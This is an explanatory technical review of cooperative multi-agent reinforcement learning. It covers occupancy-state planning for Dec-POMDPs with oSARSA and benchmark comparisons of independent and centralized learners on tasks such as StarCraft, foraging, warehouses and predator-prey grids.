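Before an episode starts, the planner can't know what the agents will observe, but it can calculate how likely each possibility is. It works with decision rules. A decision rule covers one agent at one time step and gives an action for each local history the agent might have by then. Write $d_t$ for the rules of all agents at step $t$. The occupancy state is the probability of every combination of state and joint history, given the rules chosen so far:

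$$\xi_t(s,\mathbf h)=\Pr(s,\mathbf h\mid b_0,d_0,\dots,d_{t-1}).$$

In the two-agent tiger problem, if both agents listen at the first step, the occupancy state is a table with eight entries.

| | Both hear left | Only agent 1 hears left | Only agent 2 hears left | Both hear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger on the left** | 0.361 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.011 |
| **Tiger on the right** | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.361 |

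The planner can score any pair of rules for the second step with a weighted sum over this table. If each agent opens the door opposite its sound, the sum is −12.2. If both listen again whatever they heard, it is −2. The same table also gives the next one:

$$\xi_{t+1}\big(s',(\mathbf h,\mathbf a,\mathbf o)\big)=\sum_s \xi_t(s,\mathbf h)\,T(s,\mathbf a,s')\,O(\mathbf a,s',\mathbf o),\qquad \mathbf a=d_t(\mathbf h).$$

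This formula is deterministic. *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, by Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, used this to turn a Dec-POMDP into a deterministic single-agent problem. The state is the table of probabilities, called the occupancy state, and the action is a joint decision rule. The planner receives no new information during the episode, so it needs only a fixed sequence of joint rules, called a plan. The agents themselves cannot see the occupancy state while they act, as *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) stresses.

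### How oSARSA improves a plan

For a given plan, let $\alpha_t(s,\mathbf h)$ be the reward the team can expect from step $t$ onwards if the state is $s$, the joint history is $\mathbf h$, and the agents follow the rest of the plan. The value of an occupancy state under that plan is then

$$\sum_{s,\mathbf h}\xi_t(s,\mathbf h)\,\alpha_t(s,\mathbf h),$$

which is linear in $\xi_t$. Every plan has its own linear function, and the optimal value at an occupancy state is the highest of them.

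A planner could store many such functions. Dibangoye and Buffet (2018), in *Learning to Act in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, introduced oSARSA, which stores one per time step, for the current plan only. They proved that one per step is enough to represent the value of an optimal plan from the start of the episode. However, each function is accurate only near the occupancy states that the plan passes through.

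The version by Peralez and colleagues runs as follows.

1. It starts from a blind plan, which ignores observations, and sets all the linear functions to zero.
2. At each turn it usually picks the decision rule that looks best according to the next linear function. With probability $\epsilon$, initially 0.5, it takes a rule from a set of heuristics instead.
3. It computes the occupancy state that the rule leads to.
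4. It compares the value there with the best value so far and decides whether to put the new rule into the plan.
5. At the end of the episode it recalculates the linear functions, working backward from the last step that changed.

It repeats steps 2 to 5 until time runs out.

### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

The original oSARSA picks the rules of all agents for a time step together. Peralez and colleagues split each step into one turn per agent. The second agent's rule can take the first agent's rule into account, although neither agent will see the other's action when they act. Splitting the choice loses nothing, because the maximum over pairs of rules equals the maximum over the first rule, provided that the planner rates each first rule by its best follow-up:

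$$\max_{d^1,d^2}Q(\xi,d^1,d^2)=\max_{d^1}\Big[\max_{d^2}Q(\xi,d^1,d^2)\Big].$$

The order of the agents does not matter either. An example is the last step of a two-step tiger episode, with the occupancy state in the table above, when agent 2 has heard the tiger on the left. If agent 1 opens the door opposite the sound it heard, agent 2 can expect −12.2 from opening the right-hand door, −78.3 from the left-hand door and −7.5 from listening, so its best reply is to listen. If agent 1 listens, agent 2's best reply is also to listen, which is worth −2. The planner has agent 1 listen because −2 is higher than −7.5.

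The saving comes from the second maximum. Once the other agents' rules are fixed, the planner can choose the action for each of an agent's histories separately, by averaging over the states and over the histories that the teammates might have. It never has to list whole rules. In tiger, if both agents have listened at every earlier step, the numbers are:

| Decision | Histories per agent | Pairs of rules | Single actions to score, one agent at a time |
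|---|---|---|---|
| second | 2 | 81 | 12 |
| third | 4 | 6,561 | 24 |
| fourth | 8 | 43 million | 48 |
| fifth | 16 | $1.9\times10^{15}$ | 96 |

In the worst case, the computation needed for one such choice (a backup) therefore falls from double exponential to polynomial in the size of the occupancy state. The occupancy state still grows exponentially, from 8 entries before the second decision to 512 before the fifth, unless the planner merges histories. With $n$ agents, an episode also has $n$ times as many turns.

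With only two agents, the sequential version's practical gain is smaller than the worst case suggests. The joint version uses an integer-programming solver, which rarely has to try every pair. At horizon 100, it matched the sequential version on recycling and mabc and came within 1% on tiger and gridsmall. On boxpushing, it scored 1895.16, while the sequential version scored 2366.21. It ran out of time on mars and grid3x3, and on grid3x3 it did not finish a single pass in the hour.

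### Why the planner can get stuck

The equation above assumes the planner has the value of the best follow-up. While running, oSARSA has only the value of the current follow-up, because its linear functions describe the current plan.

In the two-action game, the reward is 2 for $(a,a)$, 6 for $(b,b)$ and −10 for a mismatch. Suppose the current plan is $(a,a)$. The linear function evaluates agent 1's options assuming that agent 2 will play $a$, so $a$ is worth 2 and $b$ is worth −10. Both agents keep $a$, and greedy choices alone will never leave this pair. Alternating best responses get stuck for the same reason. The joint version of oSARSA compares all four pairs and finds $(b,b)$ immediately, but it can still get stuck in the same way across time steps, because it evaluates a new rule for the current step as if the agents will follow the old plan afterwards.

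Exploration gets the planner out more easily than it does a learner. If the planner tries $b$ for agent 1 at random, it then chooses agent 2's rule knowing this, and the best reply is $b$. When a learner tries $b$, its partner carries on with $a$ and the team gets −10. (Learners that update in turn also take account of earlier changes, but under their guarantee no update may lower the team's value.)

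Dibangoye and Buffet proved that oSARSA converges to an optimal plan if it visits every reachable pair of occupancy state and joint rule infinitely often, which means trying every deterministic plan. In an hour it can try only a tiny fraction of them, so its result depends heavily on how it explores.

### Heuristics and simulated annealing

Peralez and colleagues made two additions to help the planner explore. The first is a set of three heuristic policies. When the planner explores, it uses a random rule half the time, a rule from the blind policy a quarter of the time, and a rule from the MDP policy a quarter of the time. The MDP policy is the best policy for a team that could see the true state.

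The second addition is simulated annealing, which is meant to keep the algorithm from getting stuck in a local optimum. The planner has a probability of $e^{-\Delta/(4\epsilon)}$ of accepting a change that lowers the value by $\Delta$. At the initial $\epsilon$ of 0.5, it accepts a loss of 1 point 61% of the time and a loss of 10 points 0.7% of the time. These probabilities shrink during the run.

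They then removed the additions. The table gives the scores at horizon 100, with the better of the two learners for comparison.

| Task | Full planner | No portfolio | No annealing | Neither | Better learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.91 | 169.30 | −165.42 |
| gridsmall | 78.37 | 82.14 | 78.39 | 78.41 | 56.92 |
| boxpushing | 2366.21 | 790.68 | 2360.50 | 778.22 | 599.97 |
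| mars | 255.18 | 209.14 | 256.77 | 209.70 | 152.52 |

On boxpushing, the planner without the portfolio loses two thirds of its score and about nine tenths of its lead over A2C, even though it still has the exact model and still chooses both agents' rules. Its score of 790.68 is close to the 753.44 of the plain search by Sinha and colleagues, which also had the model. Without the portfolio, the planner's share of its full score is 89% at horizon 10, 68% at 20, 54% at 40 and 33% at 100. IQL's share fell similarly, so long episodes make this task harder even for a search without sampling noise, although the planner also gets through fewer episodes in an hour when they are longer.

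The MDP policy probably makes the difference. A team that could see the state would go straight for the large box. In this task, an agent can tell most of what it needs to know from its view and the clock, so the MDP policy's moves are still useful when the agents can't see the state. Walking towards the large box earns no credit under a plan built around small ones, and random rules seldom produce the whole manoeuvre. But on tiger, the MDP policy opens the treasure door at once, which doesn't help agents that don't know where the treasure is, and the portfolio adds only 1%.

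Annealing mattered much less. With the portfolio in place, removing annealing lowered the score on boxpushing by 5.71 points and raised it on mars. Without the portfolio, annealing improved 8 of the 16 two-agent results, worsened 4 and left 4 unchanged, which only partly supports the paper's statement that it helps in most domains. The temperature may be part of the reason. Peralez and colleagues used the same coefficient of 4 for every task, and on boxpushing, where the planner earns about 24 points per step, the acceptance rule rejects nearly every sizable loss.

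### How much of the lead comes from the model?

Peralez and colleagues give two reasons for their planner's results: its backups need little computation, and its value functions generalize between occupancy states. These reasons mainly explain why it beats the joint version. It beats A2C and IQL because it is given the model, chooses all the agents' rules together and has the heuristic policies, one of which can be computed only with the model.

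The experiments by Dibangoye and Buffet help separate the effect of knowing the model from that of choosing the rules together. Their oSARSA estimated the occupancy states from 10,000 sampled episodes instead of calculating them, and had no heuristic portfolio, but it still chose the rules for both agents centrally. They compared it with Peshkin and colleagues' distributed form of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method in which each agent adjusts its own policy. Each method could use up to 100,000 episodes or five hours.

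On boxpushing at horizon 10, REINFORCE scored 54.7, the sampled oSARSA 218.39 and a planner with the full model 223.74. Choosing the rules centrally therefore raised the score far more than knowing the exact model. On tiger at horizon 6, knowing the model mattered more. REINFORCE scored 0.3, the sampled oSARSA 2.34 and the planner with the model 10.38. Tiger's best plan depends on rare and heavily penalized mismatches, so small errors in the estimated probabilities may do more damage there.

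REINFORCE's score of 54.7 matches A2C's on boxpushing at horizon 10 (54.69), even though the two methods had different time limits and only A2C uses a critic. A2C's result in short episodes is therefore probably due to a local optimum that both methods reached, rather than to a badly trained critic or a short run.

The comparison in Peralez and colleagues' tables is a fair measure of how much achievable reward the learners miss, since all the methods had the same computing budget and all the final policies act on local histories. But the planner can't run without a model, so the comparison is not a fair test of different ways of learning. A fairer test would give the learners a comparable starting hint, and Kraemer and Banerjee's informed start is the nearest equivalent.

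### Where the planner stops

Longer episodes slow the sequential planner only moderately when the team is small, but it cannot track every history over 100 steps. Dibangoye and Buffet therefore kept only the most recent joint observations, three on tiger and one on grid3x3 and boxpushing. Three are enough for the best known tiger policy, but a short window would not work on a task where older observations matter.

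Team size is the harder limit. At horizon 10 on tiger, the sequential version runs out of time with six agents. Six agents have 729 joint actions and 64 joint observations, and after three rounds of listening the full occupancy state has 524,288 entries, compared with 128 for two agents. In gridsmall, even the full table of transition and observation probabilities becomes very large, with about 655 million entries for four agents and 100 billion for five. Peralez and colleagues suggest describing the task in smaller, loosely connected parts, or replacing the tables with neural networks and giving up the guarantee. Team size is not the only obstacle. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* reports that general planners often struggle with large problems, such as several robots finding their way through a forest, even though the robots' moves have no random outcomes.

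## Why do independent learners do well on other benchmarks?

The planner of Peralez and colleagues needs a full model of the task, so it cannot run on the large simulated games that most researchers use to compare cooperative learners. In several of those games, independent learners have matched or beaten methods that pool the agents' information during training. Many of the studies showing this use a newer learning rule than A2C, but the games also differ from the planning benchmarks in ways that affect whether learners get stuck in local optima.

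### Independent PPO on StarCraft

The best-known case is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from a strategy game. Each agent controls one unit, and the team fights units that the game's own AI controls. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained independent agents on 16 of these battles with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is an actor-critic method like A2C, but it limits how far each update can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The update maximizes the average of

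$$\min\big(\rho\,A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_i\big),$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage and the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c=0.2$, if an action had a probability of 0.30 and did better than expected, PPO gains nothing from raising its probability above 0.36.

The independent PPO agents had median win rates of 80%, 60% and 90% on three difficult maps after 10 million steps. MAPPO, PPO with a centralized critic, had reached 0%, 9% and 80% on the same maps in another group's experiments. Independent PPO also beat QMIX on all three. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own agents a critic that saw the full state, performance fell substantially on several hard maps.

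Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then removed the clipping from independent PPO, which turns it into a variant of independent actor-critic, the family that A2C belongs to. This variant did poorly on all six maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate did not make up for this, so clipping does more than slow learning down. They suggest that it suppresses updates that would ruin the team's performance, which would make each agent's environment more stable. PPO's small steps may therefore partly explain why its results differ from A2C's.

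However, small steps do not change which equilibria exist. In the same paper, relative overgeneralization caused independent PPO to fail on a hunting game that penalizes agents for attacking without enough support. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that the StarCraft maps probably lack this difficulty. They suggest that the battles let a team replace one simultaneous act of coordination with a sequence of easier ones. For example, two units that fire at the same enemy a moment apart still deal the damage of both shots, whereas two agents that push the large box at different moments do not move it.

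### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) compared three independent learners with six methods that use centralized training. The tasks included StarCraft, the climbing game and the penalty game, with the last two repeated for 25 rounds per episode. They also included level-based foraging, in which agents on a grid collect food that may take several of them to lift, and a warehouse, in which robots deliver shelves and earn a reward only for a completed delivery.

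The table gives average returns over five runs, taken at each method's best point in training. The highest possible return is known for the matrix games and for foraging, where a team that collects all the food scores 1.

| Task | Highest possible | IQL | Independent A2C | Independent PPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | 275 | 195 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Penalty game, $k=0$ | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
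| Penalty game, $k=-25$ to $-100$ | 250 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| StarCraft, *corridor* | – | 15.72 | 18.59 | 17.97 | 17.14 | 16.45 |
| StarCraft, *MMM2* | – | 13.69 | 10.70 | 11.37 | 17.78 | 18.40 |
| Foraging, 8×8, both agents needed | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Foraging, 15×15, four agents | 1 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Warehouse, tiny, four robots | – | 0.72 | 26.34 | 31.82 | 49.42 | 0.30 |

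Independent learners do fairly well on the multi-step tasks. One of them has the highest score on two of the five StarCraft maps, and independent A2C comes close to the maximum on nearly all the foraging tasks. IQL does much worse than A2C on the larger foraging grids and in the warehouse, but Papoudakis and colleagues gave the actor-critic methods ten times as many steps, because those methods do not reuse old data. IQL does reuse it, and they argue that this hurts when teammates have since changed their behaviour.

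In the matrix games, by contrast, all nine algorithms ended at a return of 50 or slightly below when the penalty was 25 or more. A return of 50 is what agents get by choosing the safe pair, which has a reward of 2, in every round. The centralized methods did no better than the independent ones, so comparing the nine only with one another would not show that they all missed four fifths of the achievable reward.

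In the climbing game, all five A2C runs ended at 175, or 7 points per round, which is the payoff of the inferior equilibrium $(b,b)$. IQL averaged 195, but its runs varied widely. If the spread that Papoudakis and colleagues report is a standard deviation, the figures match two runs at the optimum, one at $(b,b)$ and two at $(c,c)$.

### Where the comparisons stand in 2026

The newest large comparison of independent and centralized critics favours the centralized ones. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tuned independent PPO and MAPPO for each scenario and trained both with ten seeds. MAPPO had the higher median score in 29 of the 32 scenarios where they compared the two. The scenarios include StarCraft-like battles, simulated robots whose joints are separate agents, and cooperative cooking. Some of the differences are tiny, and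 independent PPO was ahead in the card game Hanabi, one battle and one cooking scenario.

Their agents did not share network weights, while those of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues did. Sharing lets one network learn from every agent's experience, and it is a form of centralized training by Amato's definition. Papoudakis and colleagues found that it raised average returns in all four groups of multi-step tasks, most clearly where rewards were sparse, but not in the matrix games. Sharing may therefore have helped independent PPO in the early StarCraft results, but the two studies also differ in their simulators and tuning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of sharing.

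In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), independent PPO and MAPPO both did well in most scenarios, and independent PPO was ahead in three. Among the methods that learn action values, however, QMIX beat IQL in several scenarios.

These rankings are unstable in the warehouse tasks. In the 2020 comparison, MAPPO beat independent PPO by 27.00 to 19.78 in a small warehouse with four robots. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, also trained both methods for 40 million steps in a small four-robot warehouse, but their independent PPO teams made 2.7 deliveries per episode and their MAPPO teams made 0.12. The MAPPO robots rarely blocked one another, but only because they did so little. If a delivery earns about one point in both versions, both 2026 results are far below the lower 2020 score. Without the older scores or a known optimum, a reader could mistake 2.7 deliveries for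 a good result.

Another recent benchmark, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis et al., 2025), would have been a better test of independent learners because its tasks demand close cooperation, and one closely resembles the planning task boxpushing. Many algorithms that lead on StarCraft did worse than standard methods on these tasks. But the benchmark left out independent learners, and all eleven algorithms it compares use centralized training.

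### Dense rewards and tasks that forgive mistakes

Frequent rewards help independent learners because they show an agent early on which of its actions are useful. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) tested PPO with sparse rewards on a randomized version of the StarCraft battles. Independent PPO won almost no battles, while MAPPO learned to win.

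Independent learners can succeed even when rewards are sparse. The warehouse has the sparsest rewards in the 2020 comparison, yet independent A2C and PPO learned to deliver shelves there, while IQL, VDN and QMIX learned almost nothing. Teams can also get stuck in a poor equilibrium when rewards are dense. Papoudakis and colleagues class the matrix games as dense because every round can bring a reward, and all nine algorithms got stuck in poor equilibria in those games.

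A second explanation is that one agent can often succeed alone in parts of many popular tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues note that an agent can do well in foraging by walking to the nearest food and trying to pick it up. But independent learners also scored 1.00 on the small foraging grid where collecting any item takes both agents, so needing a partner is not enough to make them fail.

A more likely reason is that failed attempts carry little penalty in foraging. In a two-agent foraging task that Cardei and colleagues ran, IQL had 65% fewer failed pick-ups than MAPPO, yet the two scored almost the same, 0.994 and 0.984. An agent that tries to lift an item too early loses little and can keep trying until its partner arrives. When every item requires two agents, an agent also can't settle for a smaller item that it could lift alone. The planning task grid3x3 has the same two properties. By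 contrast, the climbing game, many-robot recycling and tiger penalize an agent that acts without its partner, and boxpushing gives it a smaller reward for working alone.

### Do popular benchmarks need memory or coordination?

Researchers have also tested whether the popular tasks require the abilities that a Dec-POMDP is supposed to demand. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* describes a game in which four agents each choose an action and try to predict the others' actions. Each agent sees only what two of its teammates did on the previous step. Independent PPO agents with recurrent networks scored 9.97. Blind agents, which received no observations, still scored 8.94 with recurrent networks and 9.23 without. The blind agents relied on conventions, which their teammates could predict without observing them.

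When the experimenters replaced two of the four trained agents with partners that followed their own cycles, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every type of agent. They also trained agents from scratch beside such partners, which started each episode at a random point in their cycle. Recurrent agents did well, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed.

Some published benchmarks have a similar weakness. The same paper reports that blind agents got non-trivial scores on several robot tasks in which each agent controls some of the joints. It also cites earlier work showing that teams could solve many of the original StarCraft maps with a fixed sequence of actions.

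Tessera and colleagues tested 37 scenarios more systematically. For memory, they compared recurrent agents with memoryless ones and checked whether past observations helped predict an agent's actions once its current observation was known. For coordination, they measured how much one agent's behaviour revealed about another's, and counted a result only if it exceeded the value they got after shuffling each agent's actions.

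| Suite | Memory raises the score | Teammate's private information helps predict actions | Past behaviour of one agent helps predict another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle navigation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| StarCraft-like battles, both versions | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Robots with separate joints | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, fully observable | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
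| Overcooked, with hidden information | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Memory raised the score in 16 of the 37 scenarios, although the trained policies depended on the past to some extent in all 37. A comparison of the two versions of the cooking game Overcooked supports the method. The designers of the newer version deliberately hid information from the agents, and the share of kitchens in which a teammate's private information mattered rose from 20% to 82%.

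These tests examine what trained agents do, which can differ from what a task requires. If recurrent and memoryless learners score the same, either the task needs no memory or both stopped at the same poor policy. The second explanation may apply to Hanabi, where Tessera and colleagues attribute the small difference to the learners' failure to use their memory. On tiger, if both types of learner settled on always listening, an experimenter comparing them would wrongly conclude that the task needs no memory.

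A task can also involve coordination but reward it very little. Cardei and colleagues built a simulator in which agents divide up jobs on a map. If several agents pick the same job, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn. In 121 of 276 comparisons between two methods on the same task, the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one team lost at least twice as many turns as the other. When the researchers added a penalty for clashing choices during training, clashes fell by 22% for one method, 12% for QMIX and 4% for IQL, but the return on the original task changed by less than 0.4%. IQL still clashed almost twice as often as QMIX. On such tasks, as on the planning task mabc, a near-maximal score is weak evidence that independent learners coordinate.

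### A predator-prey study with Q-tables

Large neural networks make it hard to tell whether a result comes from the learning rule, the network or the tuning. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) gave every learner a table of values instead of a network. Two predators chase two prey on a grid, and all four agents learn. A predator can catch a prey alone by landing on its cell. An episode ends after two captures or 200 steps.

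The predators were as fast as the prey, faster, or slower, and both sides had either unlimited or limited stamina, which gives six settings. In each setting, the agents trained for 200,000 episodes on a 5×5 grid and another 200,000 on an 8×8 grid, with ten seeds per condition. The four agents can be arranged in about 280,000 ways on the small grid and about 11.3 million ways on the large one.

Under IQL, each agent had its own table and learned from its own reward, unlike the agents in a Dec-POMDP, which share a reward. Under central Q-learning, each team had one table with values for all 25 pairs of actions and learned from the team's summed reward. Each central agent took the action with the best average joint value over its partner's five possible actions, so the method learned joint values but did not use them to choose actions jointly. The same averaging leads agents to suboptimal actions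 in the climbing game.

Atif and colleagues tested every pairing of independent Q-learning (IQL) and central Q-learning as predator and prey. Central Q-learning did worse in both roles on both grids, and the difference was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to make their two captures, and its prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps. Part of the gap came from the shared reward. On the small grid, when predators and prey moved at equal speed and used the same method, giving IQL agents the team's reward lengthened the hunt by 3.3 steps, and switching to the joint table added another 4.3.

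Coordination was measured separately from speed. A pair counted as coordinated if it met two conditions. It had to capture more prey than its members did with random partners, and it had to either catch prey together or surround them more often than random predators did. On the small grid, trained predators were together at a capture more often than random ones in 20 of 24 cases, but they surrounded the prey less often in 21, mostly because both came from the same side. IQL predators narrowly met both conditions in two cases, and central predators never did. On the large grid, no pair of either type met them.

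Central Q-learning helped only when both predators took the best joint action instead of averaging. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the capture time by 42%, from 40.8 to 23.7 steps. On the large grid, it made the predators 6 to 15% slower to capture the prey in every setting, probably because the teams had seen too little of that grid. On 80 to 94% of visits to a state, the predators had never tried the joint action with the highest value in their table.

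Which method looked better on the large grid depended on how the agents broke ties between equally valued actions. Common implementations of IQL break ties by taking the first action in the list, while the central learner picks one at random. The table gives the difference in capture time when predators and prey break ties the same way. A positive number means central Q-learning took longer.

| Setting, 8×8 grid | IQL takes the first tied action | Both methods choose at random |
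|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | +5.5 | −5.6 |
| Equal speed, limited stamina | +6.4 | −10.9 |
| Faster predators | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Faster predators, limited stamina | +6.2 | −5.8 |
| Faster prey | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Faster prey, limited stamina | +13.4 | −4.6 |

Ties mattered because all values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked best and tied with one another. Agents that broke ties by taking the first action in the list, a move to the right, tended to move the same way, which looks like teamwork in some statistics. On the small grid, where the agents had tried most actions, changing the tie rule changed capture times by at most two steps. Central prey were easier to catch, and on the large grid this usually outweighed the predators' own losses, so the negative numbers in the last column do not mean that central predators hunted better.

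The agents on the large grid had passed a standard check by beating random opponents in every setting and seed. Atif and colleagues also recommend measuring how many states and actions the agents have tried, and giving all methods the same tie-breaking rule. The tie-breaking rule matters less for neural networks, which rarely produce exact ties, but the first measurement still matters because a network can also learn from too few joint actions.

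With five times as many training episodes on the small grid, the central learner's disadvantage roughly doubled, though this test used only three seeds. At equal speed, most of the gap between the methods disappeared when the researchers removed the extra reward that guided predators towards prey. They did not tune the learning rates for each method, and they wrote but did not run a version of the game in which a capture takes two predators. Their results therefore apply to a task in which an agent loses little by ignoring its partner, unlike most of the planning benchmarks on which A2C and IQL fail.
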